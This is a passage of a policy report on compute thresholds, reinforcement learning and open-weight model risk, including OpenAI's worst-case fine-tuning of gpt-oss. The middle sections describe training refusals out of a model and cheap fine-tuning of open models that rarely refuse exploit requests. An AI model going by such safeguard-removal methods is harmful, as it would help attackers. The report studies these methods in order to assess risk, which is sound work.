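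Evidence from agents, models that use tools over many steps, is mixed. *KARL* (2026), which describes a search agent, reports that reinforcement learning raised the best score among k attempts for every k tested. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a set of articles. In the hardest category, the model had to use the result of one search to write the next, for instance to find a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100 questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in five, so the claim that training "genuinely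 enlarges" the agent's abilities is stronger than the evidence.

Zhai and colleagues have firmer evidence that reinforcement learning did better than imitation. They fine-tuned another copy of the model on expert searches for the same 200 training questions, and this copy solved only 73 questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the copy could not, while the copy solved only one that the other model could not. DeepSeek's distillation widened the range of questions a model could solve, but imitation does not always do this.

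The largest comparison suggests that post-training draws out ability the base model already has. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open base models and their finished versions on three sets of agent tasks. The base models were given a simple prompt and a tolerant program for reading their tool commands. In a simulated online shop, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model completed over 85% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56% for the finished model. The finished model was more consistent, completing 26% of the tasks on every attempt, compared with 0% for the base model.

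The developers of these general-purpose products had used several kinds of later training, so Oh and colleagues could not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning. Their results by model size are more relevant to cheap fine-tuning. In the online shop, the 31-billion-parameter base model overtook its finished version after about three attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter base model had not overtaken its own after 128. A small model starts with a narrower range of solutions, so it has less to lose from later training, and it mostly gains reliability.

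### What the base model limits

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no single answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. Qu measures how often the model produces a complete solution, and how well it performs each component skill when someone has already broken the problem down. This gives three situations:

- **The model sometimes solves the whole problem.** Reinforcement learning makes success more frequent.
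- **It has the component skills but rarely combines them.** Reinforcement learning can teach the combination, provided that some attempt succeeds during training.
- **It lacks some of the skills.** Reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward, and the model first needs examples or further pretraining.

In Qu's experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some models reliably performed every component skill but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never combined the skills correctly in any training attempt. A modest number of worked examples combining the skills was enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

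In most of the successful cheap runs, including ART·E, Snorkel's financial agent and DeepScaleR, the base model already succeeded some of the time. The base model for ether0 lacked the necessary chemistry skills, so FutureHouse used solutions from DeepSeek-R1 before applying reinforcement learning. These projects are good evidence that a few hundred or a few thousand dollars can make an existing ability dependable, but weak evidence that the same money can create a new one.

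This protects a threshold on base models less than it seems to, because a developer whose base model lacks a skill can distil that skill from a stronger model and then use reinforcement learning, as FutureHouse did. The distillation can take as little compute as the 26-minute s1 run. Pretraining therefore limits reinforcement learning alone much more tightly than it limits the two methods together.

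Making an ability dependable is also an important change when attempts are risky or slow. Someone with a base model can keep trying if a program can check each result without risk. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating 256 solutions of 10,000 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP, or two minutes on an A100 at its rated speed. But an intruder whose first mistake triggers an alarm does not get 256 attempts, and each attempt in a laboratory may take weeks. For tasks like these, raising the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 35% could make a useless model dangerous, even if its pass@256 does not change.

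The research suggests a practical test that regulators can use without doing any reinforcement learning. If a base model succeeds at a dangerous task even once in several hundred attempts, reinforcement learning can probably make that success common. Failure on every attempt would not rule out the danger, because the model may have all the component skills and need only a few examples of how to combine them.

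### Proposed limits on pretraining loss

Comparisons of frontier models raise the same issue on a larger scale. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed using it as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss is calculated on text the model has not seen, by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next and averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.904 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%.

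Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with a comparison of OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's own index of overall capability. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the approximate figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

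GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The figures do not show whether reinforcement learning gave o3 new abilities or drew out what GPT-4o already had, because they do not include GPT-4o's results over hundreds of attempts. Either way, a regulator who measures only pretraining compute will miss the difference in performance between the two models.

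Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they have reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A limit on loss would have one clear advantage over a compute threshold, because loss reflects improvements in pretraining efficiency and the amount of compute does not.

The proposal's main weakness is that developers could turn to reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards it, and that it may carry a greater risk of models behaving in ways their makers did not intend. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5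 and o3 would also have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shares the concern but supports the proposal. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. They conclude that the limit is incomplete but not harmful, and that developers could add limits on later training once they had agreed on a first standard. Pachocki had also acknowledged this gap, listing advances outside pretraining among the proposal's four main challenges.

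Developers could also manipulate the measurement. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to tokens that occur there. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler change to the training data or to how the model splits text into tokens. Training methods would also improve while the limit was in force, so a company that broke it could catch up quickly.

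A limit on pretraining loss would not restrict cheap fine-tuning of small models, because they predict general text much less well than frontier models do. Like a compute threshold, the limit would apply to frontier developers, and even for them it would work only alongside some measure of the finished model.

### Reinforcement learning at frontier scale

Frontier developers can no longer get large gains from reinforcement learning with very little compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord used charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3 to compare the gains from reinforcement learning with those from letting a model reason for longer. With both methods, each tenfold increase in compute raises the score by a roughly constant amount, but that amount differs between the two.

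Raising a score on AIME from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much inference compute, the compute a model uses each time it answers. Increasing reinforcement-learning compute 100-fold raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 is consistent with this estimate, since a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

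One reason for the poor return is that reinforcement learning gives a whole attempt only a single score, whereas pretraining provides a correction for every token. Ord's earlier essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduced the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

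Developers could afford this because they started from so little. The table follows Ord's reasoning. The shares for o1 and o3 are illustrations, since OpenAI has not published the real ones, and the share for Grok 4 comes from a chart that its developer, xAI, showed at the model's launch:

| | Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
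| o1 | 1% | 1.01 times |
| o3 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | about 2 times |
| Ten times Grok 4's reinforcement learning | about 1,000% | about 11 times |

Between o1 and o3, a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added only about 9% to total training compute. The next tenfold increase after Grok 4 would multiply the total by 5.5. Writing in November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further scaling became too expensive.

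Small runs, like o1's, use little compute because they are at the start of the curve, where multiplying the compute by ten still adds little. DeepScaleR's reinforcement learning added at most 2.5% to the compute used to pretrain its base. Further training would meet the same diminishing returns, which limit how far a small developer is likely to get on a given budget. But by the chip-time estimate, a 1.5-billion-parameter model could go through a thousand times as much reinforcement learning as DeepScaleR and still stay below the law's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

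Ord also credited reinforcement learning with helping models use much longer reasoning. Most of the improvement from Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet to 3.7 came from reasoning about 30 times as long, and a smaller part came from better answers at the same length. Much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 may also come from longer reasoning. This part of the ability requires extra computation for every question a user asks.

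Ord's essay treated pretraining as stalled, and OpenAI's own figures for the period support this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from training after pretraining. The stall then ended, and Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, but thezvi doubts this. The exact rate is uncertain because OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code.

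If pretraining is improving again, base models will differ more from one another, and so will what developers can draw out of them. That favours thresholds on base models, provided the improvement comes from more compute and not only from better methods. Whether legal thresholds also capture reinforcement learning at frontier scale depends on which compute they count. A model pretrained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and then given the same amount of compute for reinforcement learning has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is above the European threshold. It would remain below the threshold if only pretraining counted, as Heim and Koessler propose.

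## Deliberately dangerous fine-tunes: OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Compute thresholds are meant to catch models that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A small model's success at competition maths or email search is weak evidence that it could do either. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which fine-tuned copies of its open model gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity before releasing the model in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that the tuned copies scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on most tests and added little to what other open models could already do.

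### How OpenAI set up the test

Developers of earlier open models usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but this is a poor guide to the risk because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing. OpenAI's team began by training gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests such as GPQA. They then used reinforcement learning to make one copy better at biology and another better at cybersecurity.

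The team assumed an attacker who is skilled in machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That budget is more than 100 times the cost of training VibeThinker-1.5B and more than 12,000 times the cost of ART·E's final run. The team also used OpenAI's own training software, which is probably better than what most attackers have. If a fine-tune this expensive does not make the model dangerous, a $500 fine-tune is unlikely to do so.

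OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets a level called "High". In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields, so o3 was the main comparison. The team left out AI self-improvement, which the framework also covers, because gpt-oss was far below High in that area.

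### Biology

Nobody can safely test a model by having it make a weapon, so the team used written questions about steps that people find difficult. The table compares the copy tuned for biology with human experts and with o3:

| Test | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss against experts | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | 20% | above | below |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab procedures | 54% | below | below |
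| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | below | one point above |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | below | below |

The one-point lead is too small to mean much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows o3 ahead on that test, as well as on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. Its results are for the release version, not the slightly earlier one in the study.

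SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the tuned copy scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1. In a broader assessment that included design tasks and manual probing, SecureBio found that the copy was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers. The tuned open model thus came close in biology to o3, a leading closed model that OpenAI did not consider dangerous enough to count as High.

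The released model scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and letting the model search the web. Much of the improvement was therefore not new ability, since the model already had much of the knowledge and fine-tuning made it available.

The tuned copy was generally the best open model in biology, but rarely by much. It was about level with Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on hands-on knowledge, and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA. On the long-answer test, it was within the margin of error of all three open rivals. It had a clear lead only on TroubleshootingBench. The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public.

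However, they had not fine-tuned the rival models or given them the same tools. The comparison therefore probably understates what an attacker could already do with the best open models, and so overstates what gpt-oss added. Judging each release by what it adds could also let a series of releases reach High in small steps without any one standing out, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge.

### Cybersecurity

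The main cybersecurity tests were capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player exploits a deliberate weakness to obtain a hidden string of text, the flag. The team trained the model on easier challenges and tested it on professional ones, counting a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. The model's score rose by less than the margin of error and ended 3 points below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack, every model, including o3, scored zero without help.

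Fine-tuning had less room to improve gpt-oss in cybersecurity than in biology, because the original model never refused on these tests and web access rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so more practice on security puzzles did little to correct these weaknesses.

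The team also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, and having it choose among several possible next steps. Neither method raised the score by more than four points. They estimated from the success rate over repeated attempts that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many tries might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers, but it would deter an intruder trying to go unnoticed on a live network.

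### What outsiders could check

OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release, so it asked outside experts to review the method. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, took part under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17 suggestions, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six urgent ones.

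The main remaining disagreement was over what counts as High. METR pointed out that o3 had already outscored experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. The judgement that o3 and a tuned gpt-oss were both below High therefore seems to depend heavily on that one test, which has 108 questions. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not reveal or explain them. Outsiders can assess the evidence that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, but they have no published standard for deciding whether either model was dangerous.

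METR also notes that OpenAI's test did not cover attackers who start from someone else's fine-tune. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss on a large scale for legitimate work and publish the result, and a much poorer attacker could then build on it.

### gpt-oss-120b's training compute

OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At the chips' rated speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, about 10^15 FLOP per second, that comes to at most:

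(2.1 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × 10^15 = 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

At 40% of the rated speed, which is more realistic, the total would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The chips can also use less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their rated speed. If OpenAI used it throughout, the upper limit would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold of 10^25, but at 40% of the rated speed the total would be 6 × 10^24. To reach the threshold, the chips would have had to average 66% of their rated speed, which is unusually high for a run of this size.

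We can check this estimate with the formula 6ND. The model uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, so 3 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP would correspond to roughly 100 to 200 trillion tokens, or 5 to 11 times as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen2.5. Perhaps OpenAI did train on that much, but the chips may instead have run well below 40% utilization, in which case the true total is lower still. The total could also be higher, because the reported hours may leave out reinforcement learning. Even on the higher estimate, though, reinforcement learning would have to add another two-thirds as much compute to reach the threshold.

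gpt-oss-120b is therefore very probably below 10^25 FLOP, by a factor of about two or three, and far below 10^26. At $2 an hour, a million-dollar fine-tune would buy 500,000 H100-hours, about a quarter of the original training, and the cumulative total would still be under the European threshold. An attacker who spent close to $10 million would use more than twice as much compute as the original training and could push the total over.

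The European threshold would not by itself have required OpenAI to test gpt-oss for severe risks. OpenAI ran the tests under its own policy, and another developer with a similar model might not run them.

### Why biology is harder to train for than hacking

Testing whether a laboratory procedure works requires someone with the right skills and equipment, so reinforcement learning has no verifiable reward. A developer can substitute written questions or a predictor's estimates, as FutureHouse did for some of ether0's chemistry, but someone has to write the questions. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has.

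Even after the team trained the model specifically to find mistakes in lab procedures, it scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA. Real laboratory work would be harder, since somebody has already planted and described the mistakes in a test.

Biology also depends more on knowledge. A small model can learn to reason for longer, but rewarding its best attempts does not give it facts it never learned. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly, the smaller gpt-oss-20b 6.7%, and OpenAI's closed model o4-mini 23.4%. Web access makes up for some of this missing knowledge, but it is less useful for the practical know-how that laboratory workers pass on in person. For this reason, TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that experts had carried out themselves and that are not available online.

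A developer can try to exploit this dependence by removing dangerous knowledge before training. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount it took from several biology datasets. The halving had no visible effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology questions as o4-mini, whose training data had not been reduced this way. More thorough filtering may work better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning as safeguards added after pretraining did. An attacker would then need to do something closer to pretraining. Researchers do not yet know which other abilities filtering would work for.

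Cybersecurity has fewer of these obstacles. A program can check whether an attack succeeded, a developer can reset a simulated network and attack it again, and much of the relevant knowledge is in public code and documentation. Security researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for about $1,500 to $1,600 and reported that it succeeded at a malicious coding task about 8% of the time (Windows Central, 2025).

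The gpt-oss result shows that an automatic reward is not enough. The model never succeeded on the simulated networks without help, so if GRPO had rewarded only completed attacks, it would have had no successful attempts to learn from. A developer could reward partial progress or start with easier networks, but a stronger base model makes the problem much simpler.

### Stronger open models in 2026

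Open models improved quickly at long attacks. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to make it available for download. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a whole simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in one of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A year earlier, no model in OpenAI's study had completed an attack on any of the five simpler networks unaided.

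Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, the best of which completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. In a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones, because it had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

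The institutes did not fine-tune Kimi K3, so its scores are closer to a lower bound on its abilities than to the worst case that OpenAI looked for. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute (AISI), similarly says that the institute made no special effort to draw out the abilities of two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and probably underestimated them slightly.

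One success in ten attempts makes reinforcement learning far more promising than none would. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of containing at least one success for GRPO to reward. Ten attempts are too few to measure the rate well, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. But Kimi K3 appears to resemble ART·E's base model, which succeeded occasionally before training and far more often afterward.

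The training would probably cost more than ART·E's $80, because each attempt is so long. AISI estimates that one full-length attempt, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten thousand attempts would cost about $460,000 with GLM-5.2 and $12,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, not counting the computation needed to learn from them. DeepSeek V4-Pro is the weaker model and would succeed less often. A casual criminal could not afford $460,000, but that is within the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

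Removing refusals, the other half of OpenAI's test, is now barely necessary for many cybersecurity tasks. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on requests to demonstrate or exploit software flaws. Five of the seven closed models refused every request, while the three open models refused five, ten and none of them. An April 2026 study of weapons-related questions found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, had dual-use abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused significantly less often. The researchers also fine-tuned it with less than $500 of computing, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. That price is for modifying an already capable model, not for making a weak one capable.

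The quality of the base model has mattered more than the last round of training in both fields. This strengthens the case for thresholds if the strongest open models are above them, because developers then have to assess those models' risks before release. The assessment would need to include malicious fine-tuning, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends, because gpt-oss would have scored zero on the long biology questions if only the released version had been tested.

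A training-compute threshold helps much less if developers can build equally strong models below it. gpt-oss-120b was trained with an estimated 3 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP and came close to o3 in biology. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models could reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. They expect safe releases would then depend on new ways to stop users from tuning a model for particular tasks, and on better societal defences against biological and cyber attacks.

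## How long a lead in compute lasts

Fine-tuning is only one reason small models catch up with large ones. Chips improve, and researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so the cost of training a model with any given ability falls even without fine-tuning. Lawmakers who set a fixed compute threshold have to account for all of these changes.

### Cheaper training also helps the leaders

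In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, ask who gains from such falls. They describe the performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars with two functions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

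Here f_h converts dollars into FLOP and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts FLOP into performance and improves with better algorithms. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

They imagine a large company, a firm with a moderate budget and an individual, each spending a constant amount on training. At first none of them can build a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the company becomes able to build one, then the firm and finally the individual. By then the company has developed capabilities that nobody had at the start. Dangerous capabilities should therefore usually appear first in the models of the largest spenders, which gives those companies and governments some time to test for them and prepare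 defences before others catch up.

Pilz and colleagues also describe conditions under which this order does not hold. If a task has a ceiling, the leaders have little left to gain once they near it, and everyone else catches up. Handwriting recognition reaches that point once accuracy passes 99%. Competition maths had reached it by 2026. Some dangerous capabilities may also come from specialised models that need little compute. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same period.

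### A fixed threshold over five years

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed to reproduce it falls threefold a year. After t years the requirement is 10^26 / 3^t:

| Years | Compute needed for the capability | What a 10^25 FLOP run achieves, in FLOP at year-0 efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
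| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^27 |

If the compute needed for the capability falls threefold each year, it drops below California's threshold almost at once and below the European one after 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). After five years it is 1/24 of the European threshold. At the 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a training run of that size would cost $290,000, even if chips get no cheaper.

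Meanwhile, the number of models above the threshold grows because developers also buy more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier, while the best models below it become steadily more capable.

Updating the threshold is hard because the two problems call for opposite corrections. Legislators would have to divide it by three every year to keep covering the same capability. Continuing to cover only the leaders would instead require multiplying it by the growth in frontier compute, which averaged about fivefold a year from 2010 to 2022. Starting from 10^25, three years of the first correction would give 3.7 × 10^23, while three years of the second, at fivefold growth, would give 1.25 × 10^27.

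Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the kind of harm. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one, so in biology the danger depends on a model's absolute ability, and the threshold should fall. In cybersecurity, defenders with a better model may find and repair flaws first, in which case a model's distance from the frontier matters more. Heim and Koessler see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the FLOP count for better algorithms. This would build the downward correction into the measure, but someone would have to estimate the adjustment, and a developer could no longer tell from its own records alone whether it had crossed the threshold.

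### The case that cheap models converge on the best

Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to stay ahead unless they meet a ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models do have one. The three MIT researchers compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on a model with a frontier developer who starts from the same sum and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. They assume that:

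- loss follows the scaling law L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because text is never fully predictable;
- chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year;
- better algorithms make each FLOP worth 2.8 times as much each year, for both developers;
- frontier compute grows fivefold a year, which leaves 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6, for the growth in spending.

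The cheap developer's effective compute then grows about fourfold a year and the frontier developer's fourteenfold. With 10^20 FLOP for the first $1,000, their formulas give:

| Years | Frontier budget | Cheap model's loss above the floor | Frontier model's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
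| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then closes, even though the frontier developer is spending more than ever. Gundlach and colleagues date the start of the $1,000 race to 2017, which would put the peak around 2020. If the race starts instead with OpenAI's larger budget for GPT-2 in 2019, the peak falls in the early to mid 2020s. Using an older scaling law with a smaller exponent delays the peak to about ten years after the start.

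The assumed 3.6-fold growth in spending hardly affects the outcome, because the gap can never exceed the cheap model's own distance from the floor, which is 0.10 after ten years whatever the frontier developer does. That growth rate is also realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though this includes the cost of serving users. Shared progress matters much more than spending growth. If better chips and algorithms stopped reaching the cheap model's developer, the model's loss would stay at 0.85 above the floor and the gap would widen towards that figure. Pilz and colleagues note that progress is shared imperfectly because frontier developers have become reluctant to publish their methods.

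Even with full sharing, the numbers show only that the models converge in loss. Concluding that they also converge in ability requires assuming that a gap of 0.09 matters less than a gap of 0.20. The ratio of the cheap model's remaining loss to the frontier model's grows from 1.8 after three years to 7 after ten and 19 after fifteen. If each halving of the remaining loss brought a similar gain in ability, the same figures would mean that the frontier developer's lead grows without limit.

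There are good reasons to think that small differences between models can matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues note that a model that learns the rules of arithmetic improves its average loss very little, because few words in ordinary text depend on them. They also note that a slight edge may decide a contest, and find that the larger developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. Two models that get each step right 99% and 95% of the time perform similarly on single questions, but if every step had to succeed, the first would finish a 32-step task 72% of the time and the second 19%. The simulated network attack that the British and American institutes used to test Kimi K3 has 32 steps.

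Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between loss and ability. OpenAI's o3 has almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scores about 18 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

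The paper's data are also mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the gap to the best model on a general knowledge test closed quickly. Among models of a fixed size, a rough substitute for fixed training compute, the gap stayed the same or grew, and Gundlach and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive. So they found convergence in the models a user can buy, but it isn't clear that the models a small developer can train are also catching up.

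Their model understates the small developer's position in one respect, though, because it assumes that everyone trains from scratch. Under its assumptions, $1,000 in 2026 buys about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Someone who downloads the Alibaba model that DeepScaleR and VibeThinker were built on starts with 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP of pretraining, about 80 times as much, and can spend the whole $1,000 on the one task they care about.

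### Hooker's critique and the record since

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker rejected compute thresholds without relying on convergence. In passages that Ansari quotes, Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of Hooker's reasons was that developers can improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a count of training compute doesn't include that extra computation.

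Supporters of regulating through compute had conceded part of this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accepts that progress in hardware and software will erode many of the mechanisms it discusses. The dispute was about how fast, and the models released since allow a rough test. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute next to scores on its capability index:

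| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

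The evidence supports Hooker's argument fairly well. Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B came out in the same month, and their scores differ by well within the margin of error despite a hundredfold difference in compute. Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 but is below the European threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds.

Kimi K2.5 also poses a problem for the thresholds, because its dual-use abilities were close to those of leading closed models even though Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, including it would have to raise the total by more than 70% to reach 10^25 FLOP.

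Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. An overall index can overstate the ability of a model that does well on popular tests. The index puts Qwen3-235B within two points of o3, but a version of the same Qwen model trailed o3 by about 30 percentage points on Snorkel's financial questions.

The table does not show that compute has stopped mattering. Models from OpenAI and Google, two of the largest buyers of chips, have the highest scores in Epoch AI's data for early 2026, though neither company has disclosed how much compute those models took. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter, which requires only that the most dangerous models lie above the threshold. That was a safe assumption in 2024, but Kimi K2.5 makes it doubtful for the European threshold and even more doubtful for the Californian one.

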